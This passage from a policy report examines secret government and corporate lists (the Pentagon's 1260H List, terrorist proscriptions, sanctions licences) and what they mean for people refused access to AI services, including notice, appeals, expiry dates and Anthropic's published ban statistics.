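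In 2009, Britain's highest court ruled that a man under a control order, which confined him for much of the day without a conviction, had to learn enough of the case against him to give his special advocate useful instructions. The government then lifted the order on him rather than disclose more. If he was dangerous, the disclosure requirement put the public at risk, but it also prevented the government from restricting him indefinitely on an accusation he could not answer.

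In American courts, the judge usually reads secret evidence alone, and Congress expressly allowed this for the 1260H List in 2024. This protects sources best and needs no extra lawyers, but it excludes anyone who knows the listed party's business. In WuXi's case, Pentagon staff misread public documents, and WuXi made the mistake obvious by comparing their figure with the fund's total assets. If the report had been secret, a judge with no reason to doubt the figure might easily have accepted it.

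Secret evidence is not always stronger than public evidence. In the British MEK case, the Court of Appeal read the closed material and found it did not help the government either. A minister may be right that the public would agree if it could see the file, but someone independent has to read the file to check.

| Method | Who sees the secret evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | Officials, and usually a judge | It may expose a source, or be too vague to answer |
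| Cleared lawyer or special advocate | A judge and the lawyer | The lawyer can't check facts with the client |
| Judge reading alone | A judge | Nobody challenges the government's account |

### Whether a warning helps the guilty

Officials often object that advance notice gives a target time to act. This is true of bank accounts, and courts have accepted it. In Kadi, the Court of Justice agreed that the first freeze has to come as a surprise, but required the authorities to give their reasons at the same time or soon afterwards. This lets a government secure the money and still hear the owner. Surprise is less justified when a government renews a freeze, because the owner can no longer move the money.

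The 1260H List does not freeze assets, so the Pentagon made a different argument for denying Hesai advance notice. It claimed that companies with notice might move assets into new firms or hide their owners. This is possible, since a listed company's subsidiary can escape some restrictions if the parent sells enough shares. But Hesai was publicly traded and already on the list, and the Pentagon did not explain what Hesai could hide that it did not already have reason to hide. The court did not rule out listing a company without notice if the Pentagon can give specific evidence that the company would use the warning to evade the listing.

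A warning can also help the government. If the Pentagon had shown WuXi its report in May 2026, the company could have pointed out the error about the fund before publication. The Pentagon would have avoided a public defeat, or at least had time to look for better evidence.

### When a court victory removes the name

A company or group can win in court but remain on the list, gaining only a fairer procedure. The outcome has depended heavily on the kind of fault the judges found.

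| Case | Fault | What happened to the name |
|---|---|---|
| MEK and NCRI, US, 2001 | No notice | Stayed on |
| Kadi, EU, 2008 | No reasons or hearing | EU gave reasons and kept the freeze |
| MEK, US, 2010 | No chance to answer the file | Removed 26 months later, after a court deadline |
| Al Haramain, US, 2011 | Two of three reasons withheld | Stayed on |
| No-fly list, US, 2014 | No notice or reasons | Seven of 13 learned they were not on it |
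| Hesai, US, 2026 | No notice | Stayed on |
| DJI, US, 2026 | Judge had not read the official reason | Stayed on |
| MEK, Britain, 2007 | Evidence did not support the ban | Removed after seven months |
| Xiaomi, US, 2021 | Weak evidence | Removed after two months |
| WuXi, US, 2026 | Misread evidence | Removed after three months |

In all three cases where judges found that the evidence did not support the listing, the name came off the list within seven months, but it usually stayed on when they found only a faulty procedure. These are well-known cases, not a random sample, and companies that lose early attract less attention. There is no official count of court challenges to compare with the UN's figures. The listed parties also differed, so Xiaomi and WuXi may have come off because the case against them was weak, whichever legal argument they had used.

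Notice and reasons let a listed party find the errors that win a case on the evidence, as WuXi did once it saw the report. They may also lead officials to drop a name with weak evidence behind it before anyone sues, which would leave no court record. The no-fly case is slight evidence of this, since seven people got an answer only after a judge forced the government to give one.

Judges have good reason to be careful about removing names themselves, because they know less than intelligence agencies about foreign armies and a wrong removal might help a real enemy. But when they leave a faulty listing in place without a deadline, the government loses nothing by delaying. After the MEK won in court in 2010, it waited more than two years for a decision. The ruling for Hesai sets no date by which the Pentagon must hear the company.

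### Which foreign users can use these rights

The UN Ombudsperson accepts petitions from anyone on the one list she covers, whatever their nationality. EU courts also hear foreigners whom the EU has listed, as Kadi's case shows. The American Constitution gives foreigners less protection. In 1999, the appeals court in Washington held that a foreign group with no property or presence in the United States could not claim due process. The NCRI could claim it two years later because it had an office in Washington.

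Many companies on the 1260H List have the American presence that a constitutional claim requires, because the Pentagon may list only companies that operate in the United States, directly or indirectly. The ruling for Hesai binds the federal trial court in Washington but not courts elsewhere. Alibaba filed its challenge in San Jose, California, according to The Next Web's *Alibaba sues the Pentagon to get off its Chinese military companies list* (2026). The judge there may follow the Hesai ruling but doesn't have to.

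Suppose the Pentagon listed the Shenzhen company that owns the Singapore robot start-up. If the parent sold robots in California, it could demand the evidence and a chance to respond. The start-up could lose Pentagon contracts because of its owner, but it would have no entry of its own to contest. If the Commerce Department instead put both firms on the Entity List, neither could bring the kind of case WuXi won, because Congress has exempted export-control decisions from that form of review. The parent could still make a constitutional claim, but the start-up probably could not, because it has no American office.

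A user who isn't on any list has even less protection. A Canadian who lost access to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 lost it because of a letter the Commerce Department sent to Anthropic. The letter didn't name him, so he couldn't ask to have his name removed. Legion, the Anthropic customer that sued, had to argue that the whole order was unlawful.

Because the government's list of trusted partners is secret, decisions about it are harder to challenge as well as harder to discover. Hesai won because the Pentagon had publicly stigmatized it and also taken away a legal right. If officials quietly strike a hospital from an AI company's customer list, the hospital suffers no public stigma and may not know that it was on the list. It would need another legal theory, perhaps that officials had interfered with its contract.

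### Whether any of this binds an AI company

The American guarantee of due process restrains the government, not private companies. If OpenAI rejects an applicant to its cyber programme without explanation, the applicant can't rely on the ruling for Hesai. The same rejection by a government agency might be unconstitutional if it also damaged the applicant's reputation and took away a legal right.

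Different rules apply when officials are behind the refusal. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that a government official may not pressure private companies into punishing someone for their views. The case concerned a New York regulator accused of pushing insurers to drop the National Rifle Association, a gun-rights group. An American critic could make the same argument if officials threatened an AI provider to get her account closed, but she would have to connect the closure to the threat. In another case that year, the Court turned away social media users because they could not show that government pressure, rather than the platforms' own rules, had caused the removal of their posts.

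An AI provider can have its own reasons for refusing a customer while also facing government pressure to do so. Anthropic restricts Chinese-owned firms under its own policy, and American officials have also pressed the industry to keep its best models from China. A refused customer would struggle to prove whether the policy or the pressure decided her case.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online services that store users' content to give reasons when they suspend an account, and lets users complain to larger platforms. It is less clear how far these rules cover an AI service that mainly answers questions. EU data protection law also gives people a right to human review of some fully automated decisions that seriously affect them. A Russian engineer in Berlin who lost his Claude account after an automatic passport check might use that right to demand that a person reconsider. He could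 not use it to overturn Anthropic's policy, because the reviewer could apply the same rule and reach the same result.

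## Expiry dates, exemptions and public reporting

Most people who lose access to an AI service will never sue, so they depend on safeguards that work without a judge. One of the simplest is an expiry date, which makes officials decide again whether a name belongs on a list.

### American terrorist listings before and after 2004

Until 2004, the designation of a Foreign Terrorist Organization expired after two years unless the Secretary of State renewed it. Congress replaced that rule with a requirement that the Secretary review each designation at least every five years, and a group now stays on the list if the Secretary neglects the review.

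The first list, from October 1997, named 30 groups. When it came up for renewal in 1999, the Secretary let three designations lapse, including that of the Khmer Rouge, a Cambodian movement that had collapsed by then. Two more lapsed in 2001, and no other group left until 2009. Under the old rule, five groups came off in seven years, when the list averaged a little over 30 names. Another 16 came off between 2005 and September 2025, while the list grew from about 40 names to 81. The removal rate fell from roughly 2 percent of the list a year under the old rule to a little over 1 percent since.

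The difference is only weak evidence for expiry dates, because the first list included groups that had faded long before and were easy to drop. Renewal also took a lot of work, since the State Department had to rebuild the file on every group every two years, even when nobody doubted that the group belonged on the list.

But renewal also gave each group a new chance to go to court, which the five-year review doesn't.

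The reviews sometimes remove names. In May 2022 Secretary of State Antony Blinken removed five groups after finding that circumstances had changed, according to The Week's *U.S. updates foreign terrorism blacklist, removing 5 extremist groups*. One was the Basque separatist group ETA, which had disbanded four years earlier. Officials will have more groups to review because the Trump administration added 25 in 2025, by The Washington Times' count (2025).

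More frequent reviews don't guarantee more removals. The EU must review its terrorist list every six months, yet the Tamil Tigers were still on it in 2025.

### The British argument over time limits

Jonathan Hall, a barrister who reported to Parliament as Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation until November 2026, proposed an expiry date for British bans in *The Terrorism Acts in 2018* (2020). A ban would lapse after a period such as three years unless the Home Secretary extended it, and Parliament could cancel the extension. Asset freezes under a 2010 terrorism law already lapsed after a year unless renewed.

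Hall mainly argued that a ban makes otherwise lawful conduct a crime, which is hard to justify once the group is no longer involved in terrorism. Lander (2018) reports in *No review process for proscribed organisations* that the Home Office itself had identified 14 banned groups that no longer met the legal test. Officials used to review every ban once a year but stopped in 2014.

The government replied that anyone affected by a ban could apply to have it lifted. Hall thought this was a poor substitute. An applicant has to show authority to speak for the group or explain how the ban affects him, and the authorities can use what he writes as intelligence against him. In 2017 an application for the Red Hand Commando, a loyalist group in Northern Ireland, failed because officials didn't consider it valid. The International Sikh Youth Federation applied in 2015, and the government refused without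 giving reasons. When the appeals commission ordered the government to give its reasons, it conceded the case on the day they were due.

Ministers also worried about the cost of reviews, and about upsetting the peace process in Northern Ireland by lifting bans that nobody had asked them to lift. Hall accepted that reviews would take staff away from other work. On Northern Ireland, he answered that if Parliament wanted to keep those groups banned, it could rewrite the test to include groups that had been concerned in terrorism in the past.

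Lifting a ban is also politically difficult. David Anderson, an earlier reviewer, wrote that it would take "almost eccentric courage" from a mainstream politician. An expiry date would require the minister to justify keeping a dormant group on the list, though the minister would still risk blame for removing it.

The UK government's *Review of the operation of the terrorism acts in 2018* (2020) rejected automatic expiry and defended a precautionary approach. It also reported that ministers had received five applications for removal since 2015 and had removed three groups as a result. This suggests that other banned groups might be removed if they applied, although those with the strongest cases probably applied first.

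Britain has lifted its bans on only five groups under the Terrorism Act 2000. The most recent was Hay'at Tahrir al-Sham (HTS), the Islamist group that led the overthrow of Syria's ruler, Bashar al-Assad, in December 2024 and whose leader became president. After that removal, 83 groups remained banned, according to *UK deproscribes Hay'at Tahrir al-Sham from Terrorism Act list* (Lester, 2025). In October 2025 a minister told Parliament that HTS was no longer an alias of al-Qaida and that lifting the ban served the national interest (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

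Ministers acted within a year when they wanted to deal with a new government. They have no such reason to act when a group has just stopped operating, so an expiry date would make the most difference in those cases.

The UK government hasn't adopted an expiry date for its bans on organisations. In May 2025 the minister Dan Jarvis said there were no plans to change the removal process, according to Parallel Parliament's *Proscribed Organisations* (2025). That November an independent commission led by the former judge Declan Morgan recommended that bans lapse after five years unless renewed, The Independent reports.

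### Exemptions for humanitarian aid

An expiry date years away doesn't help a charity that needs to deliver food this week. In December 2022 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 2664, which exempts humanitarian aid from the asset freezes on people and groups on UN sanctions lists. UN agencies and many aid groups that work with them may supply the money, goods and services that aid requires, even if a listed person receives some of them. For example, they can pay a port fee to a local authority that a listed person controls.

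The Council at first limited the exemption to two years for the list of people and groups tied to Islamic State and al-Qaida, although the names on that list had no expiry date. The Council removed the limit in December 2024.

To carry out the resolution, the US Treasury issued general licences, which let anyone who meets their conditions go ahead without applying. But these licences concern sanctions and didn't change the separate criminal ban on material support for a Foreign Terrorist Organization.

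Britain has a similar gap because it copied the exemption into its rules for UN sanctions, but not into its own terrorism sanctions or the Terrorism Act (Hall, 2026, *The Terrorism Acts in 2024*). Aid groups can ask the police to consent to a payment in advance, but hardly any do. Prosecutors have never charged a genuine aid organisation over aid that terrorists diverted. Even so, charities and their banks spend time and money assessing the risk.

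Hall prefers general licences to a fixed exemption because ministers can update them and attach conditions. A licence also moves some of the risk from the charity to the minister who issued it. A licence might have been especially useful in Syria between December 2024 and October 2025, when leaders of a group still banned in Britain were running the country.

Nobody appears to have counted the payments that Resolution 2664 made possible. British banks remain cautious, which suggests that an exemption from one law is of limited use when the same payment could still lead to prosecution under another.

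### Internet services for Iranians

The closest precedent for an AI service is an American general licence for internet communications with Iran. The Treasury expanded it in September 2022, during mass protests there, and wrote it into its regulations in 2024. According to the Treasury's sanctions office (OFAC, 2024), the licence covers services including messaging, email, social networks, video calls, games, online learning and automated translation, as well as cloud services that support them.

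The 2022 version removed two reasons for companies to hesitate. The U.S. Treasury announced that they no longer had to verify that communications were "personal". Supporting software also only had to enable communication or be incidental to it, rather than be necessary for it. The law firm Gibson Dunn, in *United States Expands Sanctions Authorization of Internet-Based Activities*, thought the changes would give exporters more confidence.

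Evidence that companies used the licence is scattered. On the day the Treasury expanded it, Elon Musk announced that SpaceX was activating its Starlink satellite internet service, and by the end of the year he said nearly 100 terminals were working in Iran. But in a forum post called *Hello, I'm from Iran*, a player quoted the new licence to the games company Electronic Arts, whose app was blocked there. One post is weak evidence, but it illustrates a limit of general licences, which allow companies to provide a service without requiring them to.

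No American general licence clearly covers AI chat services, and OFAC's list of communication services doesn't mention them. A provider could argue that a chatbot resembles automated translation, online learning or productivity software, all of which OFAC permits. But the licence is for services that support communication over the internet, and someone who asks a model to debug a program isn't communicating with another person. OFAC generally excludes payroll software because it doesn't consider such software incidental to communication.

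A cautious company might therefore offer Iranians a translation tool but not a general assistant that also translates. OFAC could remove the doubt with one line of guidance. Until it does, a provider can apply for its own licence, as GitHub did. Even with clear permission, OpenAI and Anthropic might still leave Iran off their lists of supported countries.

### Reasons and appeals in Europe

The EU's Digital Services Act requires services that store users' content to explain why they removed something a user posted or closed the account because of it. The service must identify the facts and the rule it relied on, say whether it used automated tools, and explain how to contest the decision.

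Online platforms, which also spread users' content to the public, have further duties unless they are small companies. They must accept complaints free of charge for at least six months and can't let software alone decide them. A user who is still dissatisfied can go to an outside dispute body certified by a national regulator. The platform must cooperate in good faith, but the body's decision doesn't bind it.

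The European Commission reported that these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025, and overturned the platform's decision in 52 percent of the cases they closed. Users with strong complaints are more likely to bring a dispute, so the figure doesn't mean that half of all removals are wrong.

A chatbot that answers one person in private doesn't spread anything to the public, so the complaint and dispute rules probably apply only to certain features, such as publishing a conversation through a public link. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) states that some aspects of Claude.ai fall under the Act and others don't, but its overview doesn't specify which.

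The duty to give reasons also depends on why the company closed the account. It applies when the user's content was illegal or broke the terms. A biologist in Lyon who lost her account over questions about a virus might use it, if the law treats her stored questions as content. A Russian engineer in Berlin who lost his account because of his employer, rather than anything he wrote, would have a much weaker claim. The Act therefore helps least with the restrictions that most resemble government lists.

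### What AI companies report about bans

Anthropic publishes totals for banned accounts and appeals. In the second half of 2025, it banned 1.45 million accounts and reversed 1,700 of those decisions on appeal (Anthropic, 2026). Its earlier reports, from February and August 2025, give figures for the two previous half-years.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Appeals that succeeded |
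|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |

The low success rate of appeals could mean that nearly all the bans were right, or that Anthropic seldom changes its mind. The share of people who objected is also unclear, because the totals don't separate accounts run by people from those run by software. If software ran 95 percent of the accounts banned in late 2025, and none of those accounts appealed, then 52,000 of the remaining 72,500 users, or 72 percent, objected to losing their accounts. If people ran most of the accounts, only a few percent objected.

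The headline figures don't separate bans by reason or country. They combine bans for fraud and dangerous requests with bans under the policy on supported regions, which concerns users' identity rather than their conduct. In August 2025 Anthropic's description of the figures mentioned only its usage policy, while the January 2026 version added its commercial and consumer terms and the regional policy. Some of the increase in bans may therefore come from counting more kinds of bans, unless Anthropic had included them all along.

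A serious mistake affecting one group could go unnoticed in these totals. If Anthropic had wrongly closed the accounts of 2,000 Russian citizens living abroad in the second half of 2025, those closures would have made up about 0.14 percent of its bans in that period. Only a breakdown by reason, nationality and country would reveal the problem. The published figures also end before Anthropic began checking passports in April 2026, so they can't settle the complaints from Russian users.

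OpenAI's reports on malicious use are less helpful for this purpose. They describe networks of accounts that the company shut down, such as influence campaigns and scams, so readers can learn how people misuse its models but not how often it bans an innocent customer. A useful report would also include how long appeals take and whether a person reviews them.

### Proposals for AI access lists

The Center for American Progress wants Congress to give the president a clear power to restrict an AI model temporarily. In return, any administration that restricted a model would have to disclose the restriction and face court review, whichever law it used. The think tank also suggests that Congress might be able to override the restriction.

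Disclosure would address the main problem with the present system, its secrecy. Judicial review would help customers such as Legion only if the law allowed them, and not just the developer, to sue.

A congressional override would probably be the weakest of these protections. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress can't cancel an executive decision without presenting its measure to the president, who can veto it. Congress would therefore usually need a two-thirds majority in both chambers to cancel a decision.

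An expiry date that only Congress could extend would avoid the veto problem, but the limit would have to be short. The government lifted the June order against Anthropic after 18 days, so even a 30-day limit would not have shortened it. A 30-day limit would have had more effect on the selection of trusted partners, which lasted at least 12 weeks.

The Center for American Progress cites the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act as early attempts to address these issues. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026), Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go further by requiring approval before an advanced model is released. Neither of these two bills had become law by early December.

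Powers like these govern dealings between the government and developers. Neither bill seems to set criteria for trusted partners or give refused customers the right to know why they were refused. Suppose a regulator blocked a model for everyone except 50 approved companies. The developer might have a way to contest the block, but a company left off the list would still have no way to learn why.

The coalition that wants the White House to publish its existing framework has more than 25 members from the left and right, as Stan (2026) reports in *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret*. Publication would help customers most if it included the criteria for partners, an address for applications and a deadline for replies. A rural hospital could then see whether it qualified. If officials refused it, outsiders could compare the officials' reason with the criteria and with decisions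 on similar hospitals.

### Whether published criteria help evaders

Governments and companies often reply that openness helps people get around a restriction. This is a good reason to hide some information, but the risk depends on whether they publish the criteria, the names or the methods used to detect violations.

| Information | How an evader could use it | What could still be public |
|---|---|---|
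| Criteria | An owner cuts its stake to just below the threshold | The full rule, including a test for control |
| Names of partners | A hacker learns who holds a powerful model | Totals by sector and size |
| Detection methods | A copier changes the behaviour that gave it away | An auditor's findings on accuracy |

A company that changes its behaviour to meet a published criterion isn't necessarily cheating. The Treasury publishes its 50 percent ownership rule for the SDN List. In January 2019 it removed the aluminium producer Rusal after Oleg Deripaska, a businessman also on the list, agreed to cut his stake in Rusal's parent company from about 70 percent to below 45 percent. Critics argued that he kept too much influence through associates, which is a reason to examine control as well as ownership. Hiding the threshold would not have solved that problem and would have made it harder for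 companies to learn how to get off the list legitimately.

Governments usually publish the names on a deny-list because suppliers can't obey a list they haven't seen. The public doesn't have the same need for a list of trusted partners, so officials could tell each applicant privately whether it was approved and publish only the totals. Similarly, Meta published the definitions of its tiers but kept the names secret.

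Providers can usually give a reason without revealing how they detected a problem. Anthropic could tell the Singapore robot start-up that it was refusing it because a company in an unsupported region owned most of its shares, without saying whether it had found the owner through a company register, a payment card or a tip. If Anthropic had the wrong company, the start-up could send its share register to correct the mistake.

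A customer suspected of copying a model is a harder case, because the evidence may be the pattern of requests that revealed the copying. The provider could tell the customer only that it suspected distillation, and have someone outside the team that closed the account review the evidence. This would add a check on the team's decision, though the customer would still have trouble answering such a general accusation.
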